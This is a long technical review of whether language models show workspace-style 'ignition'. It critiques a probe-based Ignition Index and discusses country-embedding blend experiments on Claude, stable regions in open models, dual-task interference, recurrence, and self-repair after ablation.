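The caption gives the listed widths in "normalised layer units", which suggests fractions of the model's depth, but most of them are far above 1, so they can't be fractions. If the slopes are in those units, a slope of 130 would mean a width of 3% of the depth, or 1.6 layers in GPT-2 XL, which is at least possible. The width listed for Pythia 1.4B is 100 times what the formula gives, as if it were a percentage, but the other rows shown don't fit that explanation.

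The most likely explanation is that the listed widths are averages of the widths of the separate fits. Suppose a model has two fits, one with a slope of 300 and a width of 0.015 layers, and the other with a slope of 0.5 and a width of 8.8 layers. The average slope is about 150, which the formula turns into a width of 0.03 layers, but the average width is 4.4 layers. Both columns could then be correct, although the mean slope would describe neither fit. This would also explain why Gemma 2 9B has the second-highest slope in the table but the same "near-flat" mark as Mamba, a mark the caption defines as an essentially linear profile.

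### What the comparisons test

A probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing to learn, so its accuracy should stay near chance at every layer. In six of the 11 models in the control, the fitted slope was exactly zero. The control shows that the real curves reflect information in the vectors, but not whether that information arrives abruptly, because shuffling the labels would also remove a gradual rise. A better control would simulate gradual rises of known width, add realistic sampling noise, and measure the slopes the procedure returned. The paper's plot of the control also covers only intact sentences, not the heavily blanked ones that produced most of the capped fits.

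The Mamba comparison has other problems. The reported p-value, below $10^{-13}$, comes from a test on the individual fits, many of which share a model. There are only two Mamba models, and the smaller one has a higher mean slope than GPT-2 Small and Pythia 70M. A rank test that treats each of the 11 models as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.2. The model averages in the table have a mean of about 149 for the standard transformers and 95 for Mamba, a gap of 57% instead of the reported 89%. Rahbar says he averaged over all the fits, but this would give a different result only if some models contributed more usable fits than others.

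Depth could also affect the comparison of slopes. The Mamba models have 48 and 64 layers, more than most of the transformers. A rise that takes a tenth of the depth covers 2.4 layers in a 24-layer model and 6.4 in a 64-layer one, so the slope per layer would be 2.7 times smaller in the deeper model even though the two curves have the same shape. There may still be a real difference between the architectures. On one agreement task, the plotted accuracy of Gemma 2 2B rises steeply in the middle layers, while that of Mamba 2.8B rises slowly throughout. It would be fairer to compare the architectures by the share of the depth each curve takes to go from 10% to 90% of its measured rise.

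Because each layer gets its own probe, a drift in the coordinates can't create a jump, as it can with the logit lens. But probe accuracy measures what a classifier can recover from a vector, not what the model has settled on. A probe that detects agreement errors doesn't measure the next-word prediction, so its accuracy can plateau while that prediction is still changing, or keep rising after the prediction has settled. Rahbar acknowledges that linear probes measure what is "linearly accessible" rather than what the model computes with. He leaves for future work the obvious check of removing the information at the transition layer to see what that disrupts.

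He also lists these limitations:

- Depth is an imperfect substitute for time, and standard transformers lack the recurrence that the theory requires. He therefore describes the index as measuring "structural ignition analogs".
- The probes cover only the last token, while a workspace involves many positions.
- He hasn't tested whether the index predicts how well a model generalizes.

### Predictions that failed

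Rahbar fixed four hypotheses before collecting the data, and reports that three were not confirmed in the predicted direction. One was that larger models in a family would have steeper slopes. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the slope rose and then fell with size, and in Gemma 2 and Mamba the larger model had the lower slope. He argues that mid-sized models have little capacity to spare for the probing tasks, so they concentrate the relevant features in a few layers, while larger models can spread them out. He proposes testing this by varying task difficulty at a fixed model size.

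The apparent peak at the middle size could be noise, so it may be too early to explain the pattern. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap, at 86 to 211 for GPT-2 Medium and 50 to 193 for GPT-2 XL.

He also predicted that slopes would rise with input strength, but several models had their highest slopes at strengths between 0 and 0.4. He suggests that information from a weak input either crosses a threshold at a single layer or fails to get through, whereas information from a strong input can build up gradually over many layers. A simpler explanation is that, as he observed, near-chance accuracy produces degenerate fits, which would give high slopes for weak inputs even if the model had no threshold.

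He also misreads the brain result he cites in support of the prediction. Del Cul and colleagues fitted one S-shaped curve across all the delays. A longer delay is a point farther along that curve, so the slope can't rise with the delay. The hypothesis makes sense only if each input strength has its own curve, as it does when the curve runs across layers.

The prediction about training had more support in one model. He expected the slope to jump when the model learned to copy patterns from earlier in the text, around step 2,000. In Pythia 410M, the slope rose from 39.6 to 66.0 at step 256. In Pythia 1.4B, he found no clear change point, and the slope was near zero from step 4,000 to the end of training, yet the results table lists a slope of 175.7 for the fully trained model. The training analysis used only 200 sentences per task, which may explain the discrepancy, but a measure that can vary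 this much for the same model isn't reliable enough to rank different ones.

### Fitting the curve over input strength

A corrected index would fix the layer and fit the response against input strength:

$$g_\ell(s) = y_{\min,\ell} + \frac{y_{\max,\ell} - y_{\min,\ell}}{1 + e^{-\gamma_\ell (s - s_{0,\ell})}}.$$

Here $s_{0,\ell}$ is the threshold at layer $\ell$ and $\gamma_\ell$ is the steepness across input strength. If ignition occurs, $\gamma_\ell$ should be low in the early layers and rise sharply at some depth. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that the workspace theorists propose a similar comparison, in which a threshold appears in the contents that a lens decodes but not in earlier layers.

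Rahbar's data already contain the necessary grid, with accuracy at every layer for six input strengths, but the grid is unsuitable for two reasons. The strengths are 0.2 apart, so they can't resolve a narrow transition any better than whole layers can, although adding more strengths near the threshold would be easy. Also, blanking out words removes some completely and leaves others intact, rather than gradually weakening the evidence in a sentence.

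Suppose a task depends on two words, and the probe is always right when both survive and otherwise guesses between two options. At input strength $s$, both words survive with probability $s^2$, so accuracy is $50 + 50s^2$ percent, or 52% at a strength of 0.2, 68% at 0.6 and 100% at 1. The curve bends upwards and individual sentences split into two groups, but the blanking causes this split, not the model. Rahbar also describes adding random noise to the embeddings, which weakens every word gradually, but all his main results use blanking. The mixed-embedding experiment on Claude avoids the problem by blending two words in small steps.

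Even a correctly measured steep average can come from either graded responses or a split into two states, as Sergent and colleagues showed with vowels, so the measure has to use single inputs. Their data also allow a second test, using trials where people reported hearing nothing. Brain activity on those trials should increase with loudness if the response is graded, but stay at the no-sound level if it splits. The data fit the split better. A similar test on a language model would check whether the internal response still grows with input strength among inputs that leave the model's answer unchanged.

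Carrying over the statistics from the brain study is risky. van Rooyen designed a test in which the input strength is the number of clues that a text gives about an unnamed concept, and the response is the output of a linear decoder at one layer. The test compares a graded model of the responses with a two-state model by how well each predicts data that it hasn't seen:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\big[\log Q_{\text{two-state}} - \log Q_{\text{graded}}\big],$$

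where $Q$ is the probability a fitted model gives to $n$ held-out responses, and a positive $\Delta$ favours two states.

Van Rooyen first ran the test on simulated data that were graded by construction, before applying it to a language model. The statistical models from the vowel study, unchanged, wrongly found two states in 989 of 12,000 simulated datasets, with an error rate of 65% in the worst of the twelve settings. The errors came from variation between concepts. If one concept needs two clues and another needs six, four clues give a high response for the first and a low one for the second, and a statistical model with a single shared threshold fits the mixture as two states. Borderline prompts for a language model will almost always vary in this way, because a deterministic model has no variation between trials of the same prompt.

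A version that van Rooyen adapted to language models made no such errors on the same data and found two states in 599 of 600 datasets that had them, though these were easy cases. Its confidence intervals were too narrow in half of the graded settings, so van Rooyen doesn't consider it ready for confirmatory use and has published no results from a real language model. The audit didn't cover the Ignition Index, which van Rooyen says would need one.

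## What happens to ambiguous inputs across layers

Anthropic has run a version of this test on Claude, keeping the layer fixed and changing the input in small steps. It added the experiment to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* after Dehaene and Naccache had drafted their reply, in which they objected that the study hadn't demonstrated ignition.

### The test that Dehaene and Naccache asked for

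In their 2026 reply, Dehaene and Naccache accepted that the workspace in Claude has a limited capacity, but they found no evidence that a content either enters it completely or stays out. In their theory, a content can vary in intensity once it is in the workspace, but whether it gets in at all depends on whether other contents are already using the limited space.

They proposed three experiments:

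- Show a model that accepts images the same picture at different contrasts. The representations that the Jacobian lens picks out, which Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, should switch on at a threshold, while activity in earlier layers should rise steadily with contrast.
- Present stimuli exactly at the threshold and check whether the responses split into two groups from run to run.
- Ask the model to hold two concepts in mind at once. Contents that compete for one workspace should interfere with each other, as they do when people attempt two tasks together.

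The experiment Anthropic added covers the first two, but it uses words instead of pictures, and a blend of two words instead of a fainter version of one.

### Blending two countries

Researchers can give a model an embedding vector that doesn't correspond to any word. Gurnee and colleagues took the embeddings of two country names, $e_A$ and $e_B$, and mixed them in proportion $\alpha$:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

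They put the mixture in the blank of sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The blank contains country B at $\alpha = 0$, country A at $\alpha = 1$, and an equal blend at 0.5. For each of the 640 combinations of 16 country pairs and 40 sentences, they moved $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the position of the blend.

They then located each vector on the line between the two pure cases. If $x_\ell(\alpha)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, its "projection share" is

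$$p_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\big(x_\ell(\alpha) - x_\ell(0)\big)\cdot\big(x_\ell(1) - x_\ell(0)\big)}{\lVert x_\ell(1) - x_\ell(0)\rVert^2}.$$

A share of 0.3 means the vector lies 30% of the way from country B to country A. The share is always 0 at one end of the range and 1 at the other, so the informative part is how it changes in between.

In the early layers, it rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38 (on a scale from 0 to 100), it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched at a threshold value of $\alpha$. The switch remained about as sharp in all the later layers. The threshold varied between trials, so Gurnee and colleagues plotted each trial relative to its own threshold to keep averaging from making sharp curves look gradual.

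They also used the Jacobian lens to see when a country became readable, recording the rank of whichever of the two names ranked higher. In the first layers, neither ranked high. A few layers later, a name ranked high if the input was close to one of the pure cases, but not if it was evenly balanced. By layer 38, a name ranked high even for the most ambiguous blends. They repeated the projection using only the part of each vector along the two names' lens directions, and the result looked much the same.

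### How quickly the response sharpens

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues measured sharpness by the transition width, the change in $\alpha$ that takes the share from 10% to 90%. A response exactly proportional to the mixture would have a width of 0.8. They calculated two widths for each prompt, one for the J-space component (the part of the vector along the two names' lens directions) and one for what remained of the vector after they removed its 16 strongest lens directions.

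Both widths were large in the early layers and fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. The J-space component had a somewhat narrower transition throughout and reached its minimum earlier. The change is more gradual than the main result suggests, because it takes about a fifth of the model's depth and begins well before layer 38, where the workspace band starts. If the appendix uses the same 25 evenly spaced layers as the rest of the study, the steep part of the curve includes about six measured layers.

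Gurnee and colleagues then looked at the most ambiguous inputs. For each pair of countries, they found the value of $\alpha$ at which the average response was most evenly balanced between the two, and plotted the share for every trial at that value. In early layers, the shares clustered near 0.5, as they would if the vector simply reflected the mixture. About halfway up the model, most J-space shares were near 0 or 1, but many of the shares for the rest of the vector were still near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace band, both sets of shares had split into two groups, the J-space shares more cleanly.

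The order fits the workspace theory fairly well. In Dehaene and Naccache's account, ignition also amplifies the circuits that first extracted the information, so a split that starts in the workspace should spread beyond it. But the J-space could split first without causing the rest of the vector to split. Researchers could test this by holding the J-space component halfway between its values for the two countries and checking whether the rest of the vector still splits.

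The separation between the two components is also imperfect. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that about 25 lens directions are typically active at each position in the workspace layers, so removing 16 probably leaves some of the J-space behind. This would make the two components look more alike than they are.

### A threshold that doesn't depend on the lens

The projection share doesn't use the unembedding or softmax, and it compares each vector only with two others from the same layer. The switch therefore can't come from a mismatch between the coordinates of early and late layers, or from softmax exaggerating changes near 50%. The activations themselves change near layer 38, where the border also appeared in the lens-based measurements.

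That answers only part of the objection. The comparison between the J-space and the rest of the vector still depends on the lens, which gives noisy results in the early layers. The projection also measures position only along a single line. Suppose country B is at (0, 0), country A is at (10, 0), and the vector for a blend is at (3, 4). The blend's share is 0.3, even though it lies 4 units from the line. If a blend of France and Spain resembled some third country, we might not see this from the share.

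The measurements also cover only the model's activations. In the vowel experiment, the listeners' reports split into two groups as well. The equivalent here would be to ask Claude which country the sentence named and see whether its answers switched at the same value of $\alpha$ as its activations.

### Where the two peaks come from

Dehaene and Naccache asked for a split across runs, but the same blend in the same sentence always gives the same share. The two peaks therefore come from different sentences and pairs of countries. The words around the blend supply the variation that may have come from the listener's changing state in the vowel experiment.

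A sharp threshold that varies a little from sentence to sentence almost automatically produces two peaks. Suppose the thresholds for one pair of countries are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the model is given a blend at 0.5. If each transition is 0.02 wide, only the tenth of sentences whose thresholds lie within 0.01 of 0.5 give a share between 10% and 90%. The rest give shares near 0% or 100%. The two peaks are therefore largely a consequence of the sharp threshold and add little independent evidence.

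The opposite mistake is to interpret gradual responses with varied thresholds as two separate states, which happened with the vowel study's statistical models in van Rooyen's simulations. Gurnee and colleagues' result is less vulnerable to this error because they measured the width of each prompt's curve separately.

### How far a blend resembles a faint stimulus

In training and ordinary use, a model receives only the embeddings of actual tokens, never a blend such as the vector halfway between "France" and "Spain". The middle layers may move an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar one, which would help correct small errors whether or not the model has a workspace.

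The experiment also has no equivalent of an unseen stimulus. In the masking experiment, people often reported seeing nothing when the mask followed the digit closely. Here, both ends of the range are clear words, and by layer 38 one of the names ranks high even for the most balanced blend. The experiment therefore tests which of two words the model settles on, and provides little evidence about whether a weak input would be detected at all. Mixing a country's embedding with a neutral vector, such as the average embedding over the whole vocabulary, would be closer to the faint image that Dehaene and Naccache had in mind.

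Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, describes a more natural kind of ambiguity in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited replies to the Anthropic study. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. One input was "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. The words read like prose, but the line break suggests a song or a poem.

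At the line break, the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", and soon afterwards "song" or "poem". When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much less common and the genre appeared at an earlier layer, just as clear inputs became readable earlier than ambiguous ones in the country experiment. Nanda calls these results preliminary. They don't show whether the model switches between prose and verse at a threshold, because the researchers didn't vary the evidence in small steps.

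### How stacked layers can sharpen a boundary

A stack of nonlinear layers can produce a sharp threshold without loops. If each layer multiplies an input's distance from the boundary between two alternatives by 1.3, then 20 layers multiply it by $1.3^{20} \approx 190$. An input that started half a percentage point from the boundary would end up 95 points away if nothing limited the growth.

In a real model, something has to limit it, because the vector can't keep moving past the pure cases indefinitely. A simple rule with this property multiplies the log-odds of the share by 1.3 at each layer:

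$$\ln\frac{p_{\ell+1}}{1-p_{\ell+1}} = 1.3\,\ln\frac{p_\ell}{1-p_\ell}.$$

Near a share of 0.5, this multiplies the distance from the boundary by 1.3. Shares of 0 and 1 stay where they are. If the share at the start equals $\alpha$, the rule gives these results:

| Layers completed | Combined gain at the boundary | Transition width in $\alpha$ | Share for a 55:45 blend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 55 |
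| 5 | 3.7 | 0.29 | 68 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 0.08 | 94 |
| 15 | 51 | 0.02 | over 99.9 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.006 | over 99.9 |

Every layer of this toy network does the same thing, yet the early layers follow the mixture fairly closely and the later ones switch at a threshold. Clearer inputs settle sooner. A 70:30 blend passes 90% after 4 layers, a 55:45 blend after 10, and a 51:49 blend after 16. If the thresholds varied slightly between sentences, the responses to balanced blends would also split into two groups. The network reproduces most of the main findings on Claude even though it has no workspace.

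A gain of 1.3 is a modest assumption. Each layer adds an update to the vector, and that update only has to include 30% of the existing difference between the two countries, in the same direction. Fact retrieval could provide this. In his commentary, Nanda describes how a model that reads "Michael Jordan" looks up associated facts, such as "basketball" and "Chicago", while still at the name's position. A blend slightly closer to France than to Spain might likewise retrieve mostly French facts, and each would move the vector further towards the one for France alone.

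In the simplest version of this explanation, the gain is the same at every layer and the width shrinks fastest at the beginning. In Claude, however, the width stayed large until about layer 21, fell until about layer 42 and then levelled off. The gain would have to be concentrated between those layers, but it could still be modest, since narrowing the width from 0.80 to 0.08 over 20 layers takes a gain of about 1.14 per layer.

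Gurnee and colleagues found strong amplification in Claude, but mostly at later layers. They passed single directions through the next layer's MLP block and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. For the lens directions, the ratio was near 1 before the workspace band and rose to roughly 10 within it. Much of the narrowing happens before layer 38, so this amplification probably doesn't explain it. The measurement is also a rough guide to sharpening, because it tests each direction alone, while the threshold depends on how a layer treats the difference between two countries.

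Running one layer 20 times gives the same numbers as running 20 identical layers once each, so a threshold curve can't show whether a loop or a stack of layers produced the amplification.

### Stable regions in open models

The stable-regions study by Janiak and colleagues provides the best evidence that this kind of threshold is common in language models and doesn't require the content to be a concept in a workspace. Their blended prompts produced curves that were flat, then steep, then flat again, and they concluded from this that the vectors after the first layer fall into stable regions. A small change to a vector barely alters the output within a region but alters it a great deal at the boundary between two regions.

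The main measurements covered two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and three Qwen2 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion, all on 10-token prompts. The response was the distance the final vector moved divided by the total distance between the two ends of the blend, so a perfectly even response would have a slope of 1 throughout. The steepest slope on each curve measured how sharp the boundary was.

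In Qwen2 0.5B, the pairs with a steepest slope above 10 ended in different tokens, and the pairs below 1.2 ended in the same token. Some of the pairs that ended in the same token had almost nothing else in common, such as two unrelated passages that both ended in a comma. Janiak and colleagues interpret the regions as groups of prompts with similar meanings. These examples suggest that, at least after one layer, the regions group prompts by their last token, because the vector at that depth still mostly encodes the token just read.

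Two further results bear on how the boundaries form:

- As a blend moved from one prompt to the other in Qwen2 0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the gates in the last layer's MLP block changed sign, but the output usually jumped only once. So the jump doesn't seem to come from a single neuron switching on. (Janiak and colleagues counted only the gates that differed between the two ends, so the true number of changes is probably higher.)
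- Blending after layer 7 of Qwen2 1.5B, instead of after layer 1, gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump in the middle. This is what stacked amplification would predict, since the blend then passes through 21 more layers instead of 27.

They also drew maps of the space around three prompts in OLMo 7B, colouring each point by which prompt's output the model's output there most resembled. Before training, the colours blended into one another. As training progressed to 2,750 billion tokens, solid areas of colour formed and the borders between them sharpened. In some maps, one area appeared to split into two.

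Depth alone doesn't create the boundaries, because the untrained model had just as many layers. Training has to produce layers that amplify the right differences. Depth also doesn't fully explain the effect of model size. Janiak and colleagues report that the curves got sharper as models got larger within each family, yet Qwen2 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers.

These findings make the country experiment less surprising. One of Janiak and colleagues' clear jumps came from two prompts that differed only in whether they ended in "very" or "in", words that a workspace would hardly hold. But they measured only the final vector, so their results can't show at which layer the response became sharp. Gurnee and colleagues' main contribution is to place that change in the layers leading up to the workspace band.

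Running the country experiment at every layer of OLMo or Qwen2, and at several points in training, would connect the two findings. If the sharpening always ended near the start of a workspace band, the stacked-layer explanation would at least be incomplete without a reason why the gain is concentrated there.

### Two tasks at once

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test close to the third experiment that Dehaene and Naccache proposed. They asked Claude to copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two things, either two groups of concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or one group of concepts and the arithmetic problem $3^2 - 2$. They then used the Jacobian lens to see what was in the J-space at each copied token.

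| Pair of tasks | Chance that the second was present where the first was | Same chance in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Concept and sum | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The control used the second task's presence from a separate prompt that gave Claude only that task. Two concepts shared tokens about as often as chance would predict, so they didn't compete. A concept and the answer to a sum rarely appeared at the same token. Giving Claude a concept to think about as well as the sum moderately reduced the share of trials in which the answer ranked among the lens's top five words somewhere in the response, from 95% to 72%.

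In another experiment, Claude read a long list of unrelated words. At any one position, only about six of them were present across the workspace layers, and one or two at any single layer. Words from one category could almost all be present together, but a few words from a new category were enough to displace them.

Both results fit a limited workspace better than ignition, because they show that some contents displace others but not that a content enters all at once. The two tests could be combined by having the model do a sum while it processes the country blend. If the blend passes through a limited workspace, the sum should move or blur its threshold. If the threshold comes from general-purpose amplification in the layers below, the sum should make little difference. Neither the study nor the replies to it report such an experiment.

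### What the results support, and what the experts concluded

"Ignition" involves four claims. The experiment gives good evidence for an input-strength threshold, provided that changing the mixture counts as changing the strength. It also supports bimodality for borderline inputs, though across different prompts and not across repeated trials. It gives no evidence for self-amplification through loops or for maintenance after the input has gone.

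Gurnee and colleagues describe the effects as "ignition-like" and use them mainly as evidence that the start of the workspace band is a real feature of the model. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism that brings content into the J-space.

Dehaene and Naccache added a note in response to the new analyses but didn't withdraw their original verdict. In the note, they interpret the country experiment as a quick transition in the J-space from an ambiguous state to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They describe the drop in performance on the double task as moderate and conclude that the system has a limited capacity, though perhaps not one like ours. Elsewhere, they treat the lack of recurrent activity as a separate and important difference from the brain.

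The two other replies in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues don't discuss ignition directly. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who work on AI consciousness and moral status, accept that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with, but they want more evidence that these form a single workspace-like structure. Among other things, they say an account of how information gets in is missing, and an explanation of the threshold would need to include one.

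Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory, but he suspects that some of the evidence in the part of the study that includes the ambiguous inputs has other explanations or won't hold for other models. When he compared the lens directions across the layers of Qwen 3.6 27B, he found blocks similar to those in Claude but less distinct, with two or three overlapping bands where Claude has one workspace. The replications he lists don't include the country experiment. That experiment needs only a model's embeddings and activations, so anyone with an open model could run it.

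## Whether a settled state sustains itself

The country experiment showed that a forward pass can have a sharp threshold and push borderline inputs to one side or the other. It didn't show what keeps the winning country in place afterwards. In the workspace theory, ignition also involves activity that amplifies itself through loops and outlasts the stimulus, but a standard transformer has no loops within a pass.

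### The argument from missing loops

The case against ignition in a single pass is short:

1. Ignition requires activity that sustains itself.
2. Activity can sustain itself only if it feeds back on the units that produce it.
3. In a single pass, no layer receives its own output.
4. So a single pass can't ignite.

Brains need feedback because neural activity fades. Suppose a group of neurons keeps 80% of its activity from one moment to the next, and connections from the group back to itself add a further share $w$:

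$$a_{t+1} = (0.8 + w)\,a_t.$$

Without feedback ($w = 0$), 11% of the activity remains after ten steps. With $w = 0.2$ the activity holds steady, and with a larger $w$ it grows until the neurons reach their maximum firing rate. The same feedback loop can therefore both amplify and sustain a signal. This is consistent with Dehaene and Changeux's simulated network, in which ignition failed without top-down connections.

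All three premises are open to challenge.

### Layers as steps in time

No layer of a standard transformer receives its own output, but a stack of layers that all compute the same function gives the same result as a loop that applies that function repeatedly. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a feedforward network can reproduce a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. Within that limit, the feedforward network can do more, because its layers don't have to be identical. Dehaene and Naccache accept that depth "could mimic the temporal dynamics of the human workspace".

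A stack of layers could emulate a loop, but trained models don't necessarily do so. Dehaene and Naccache cite evidence that they do, including *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025), a study of image models. The study compared the representations at every pair of layers and found a few contiguous phases of similar layers. The researchers then trained small substitutes that apply the same block of weights repeatedly within a phase. When a simple classifier sorted images using the model's output, a substitute for DINOv2 with only two distinct blocks recovered 96% of the original's accuracy, and one with three recovered 98%.

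This is fairly good evidence that neighbouring layers do similar work, but weaker evidence of a loop in the original model. The researchers trained the substitutes to imitate the original, and two networks can reach similar outputs in different ways. The substitutes also needed more than one block. For a state to sustain itself in such a network, a repeated block would have to leave the state roughly unchanged, and classification accuracy doesn't measure that.

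A transformer's fixed depth limits how long a settled state can last, not whether the state sustains itself while the layers are running. Fixed depth is nonetheless the usual objection to calling such a state self-sustaining. If a prediction settles at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, only 12 layers remain to sustain it. Gurnee and colleagues contrast this with the human workspace, which can hold and develop a thought over an indefinite number of cycles. But if an experimenter switched off a looped network 12 steps after removing its input, we would still say that its activity had sustained itself for 12 steps.

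Dehaene and Naccache raise a stronger objection, which emulation doesn't answer. A transformer works only in what they call a "reactive mode", so it has no activity without input. It can't reproduce the patterns of spontaneous activity in a resting brain, which sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury disrupt.

Persistence also may not need feedback. Gurnee and colleagues mention "activity-silent" accounts of human working memory, in which temporary changes to synapses hold an item until a cue reactivates it. Attention gives a transformer something similar, because later positions can retrieve the vectors that the model computed at earlier ones, so the model doesn't need to keep an item active. This isn't ignition, though, because a stored vector is not a sustained, widespread state of activity.

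### Defining ignition by what it makes available

The remaining premise, that ignition requires self-sustaining activity, is partly a matter of definition. Dehaene and Naccache include "sustained" in their description of ignition, but they describe conscious access by its function, as the entry of a content into a workspace from which the rest of the system can use it. On that view, it may be enough for the system to select one content and make it widely available, however briefly.

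Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence of wide availability in Claude. They switched off the 1% of attention heads in the workspace layers that were best at copying the Jacobian lens's word directions from one position to another. At the most affected layers, only 67% of the lens's top 25 words stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off randomly chosen heads. The next-token prediction changed at just 5% of positions (2% for the random heads). But when the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activations and asked about it, the rate at which Claude reported the concept fell from 54% to 9% with the heads switched off. These heads seem to matter much more for making a concept available for report than for ordinary prediction.

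Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, offers a definition of ignition that doesn't mention late or long-lasting activity. Take a candidate workspace $S$ and call the rest of the network $R$. The capacity $C$ depends on how strongly $R$ can drive $S$ and how strongly $S$ can drive $R$. The alignment $A$, between 0 and 1, measures whether the patterns that $R$ can produce in $S$ are the same ones that affect $R$ in return. The amount of information traffic that the workspace actually carries is

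$$Q = C \times A.$$

A network with a capacity of 10 and an alignment of 0.1 has a $Q$ of 1. If a change of state raises the alignment to 0.8, $Q$ rises to 8 even though no connection has become stronger. Kanai proposes that ignition is a rapid rise in $Q$ of this kind. In a simulated network, weak inputs did not open the route through the workspace, but stronger ones opened it steeply.

This definition still requires a loop. The same network $R$ has to both send information to the workspace and receive information from it, which Kanai says distinguishes the workspace from a feedforward relay. In a forward pass, a middle layer receives information from the layers below and sends it to the layers above, which are different components. Someone could treat the lower and upper layers as the same component at different times, but their weights differ, so this would need the kind of evidence that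 exists for image models. Kanai tested the measure on simulations and on brain recordings from four anaesthetized macaques, and acknowledges that it doesn't yet explain how contents compete for the workspace.

If ignition were defined without a loop, a single forward pass could qualify, but the definition would omit the requirements that are hardest for a transformer to meet. It is more informative to ask whether the later layers do anything to hold a settled state in place.

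### Copying, re-reading and restoring

Because layers only add to the residual stream, nothing in it fades, and "Warsaw" could remain on top for five layers without any layer acting to keep it there. A settled answer can persist in three ways:

- Copying. The residual stream carries the answer forward, and later layers leave it alone.
- Re-reading. Attention fetches the same evidence from the prompt again and adds to the answer's score.
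- Restoring. Later layers respond to the settled state itself and push it back after a disturbance.

Only restoring resembles self-sustaining activity, but all three look the same in an undisturbed run. The commitment layer can't distinguish them either, because by definition the top token doesn't change after that layer. Distinguishing them requires changing the state and following what happens.

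Suppose the correct answer leads its rival by a margin of 4 at layer 20 and by 6 at the end. A researcher then reduces the margin at layer 20 to 1.

| What the later layers do | Final margin, undisturbed | Final margin after the push |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state and add the same updates as before | 6 | 3 |
| Restore the state | 6 | close to 6 |
| Multiply whatever margin they receive by 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

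The same layers can restore some states and amplify differences between others, as in the toy network that sharpened blends of two countries. After five layers, blends with shares of 90% and 80% end up about half a percentage point apart, because both have moved almost all the way to the same country. Blends of 55% and 45% end up 36 points apart. The network has no loops, which shows that a stack of layers can in principle hold a state near one of two alternatives without them. The flat parts of Janiak and colleagues' curves suggest that real models do something like this with changes made after the first layer. But the vector at that depth mostly encodes the last token read, so the curves don't show that later layers keep a settled answer stable.

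### Self-repair after ablation

Researchers call the deletion of a model's component an ablation. The output often changes less than the component's contribution would suggest, because other parts of the model compensate, and researchers call this self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda used in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*:

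$$\Delta \text{logit} \approx -\text{DE}_{\text{head}} + \text{self-repair}.$$

DE is the direct effect, the amount an attention head itself adds to the correct token's score. If a head adds 2 and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.8, self-repair is 1.2.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trace this line of work to the "Hydra effect" reported by McGrath and colleagues in 2023, in which other layers compensate when one is ablated. Rushing and Nanda found the same effect in more model families. They identified two partial causes: rescaling by layer normalization, and "anti-erasure" neurons in the late layers, which counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed.

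Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is something simpler than a model defending its answer. They asked four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. They turned the core's signal down in steps instead of deleting it. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 was its normal value, 0 was neutral, and −1 was the value it takes for the opposite statement. At each dose, they measured how much each later component contributed to the original verdict.

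A component that switches on to make up for a lost signal would stay at its usual level until the signal had fallen far enough, then rise. Most components followed a straight line instead:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components that the core could affect. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which have a negative slope and work against the core in the intact model. The other 16 were "relays", which work with it. One counterweight in Gemma 2 9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the dose fell. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three doses, and these lines predicted the results at doses in between, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

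On this account, deleting the core doesn't call up any help. It releases opposition that was there all along.

Ignition would need components that strengthen whichever answer is winning, and counterweights don't do this. Suppose that at dose $\lambda$ the core adds $4\lambda$ to the margin of "true" over "false" and the counterweights add $-1.5\lambda$, for a total of $2.5\lambda$. The counterweights soften the effect of weakening the core, but they also reduce the core's effect at full strength, and the verdict still flips at a dose of 0. Relays come closer, but a linear response has no threshold.

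The evidence is limited to one kind of task, and the linear relationship holds only between doses of 1 and −1, beyond which the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

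Other results fit this account only in part. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia 410M one at a time. As these heads were removed, a group of copy-suppressing heads lost nearly all its strength, which looks like a counterweight being released. But backup heads also contributed more. When the researchers cut only the direct path from the removed heads to the backup heads, this increase disappeared, so it must depend on indirect effects of the removal.

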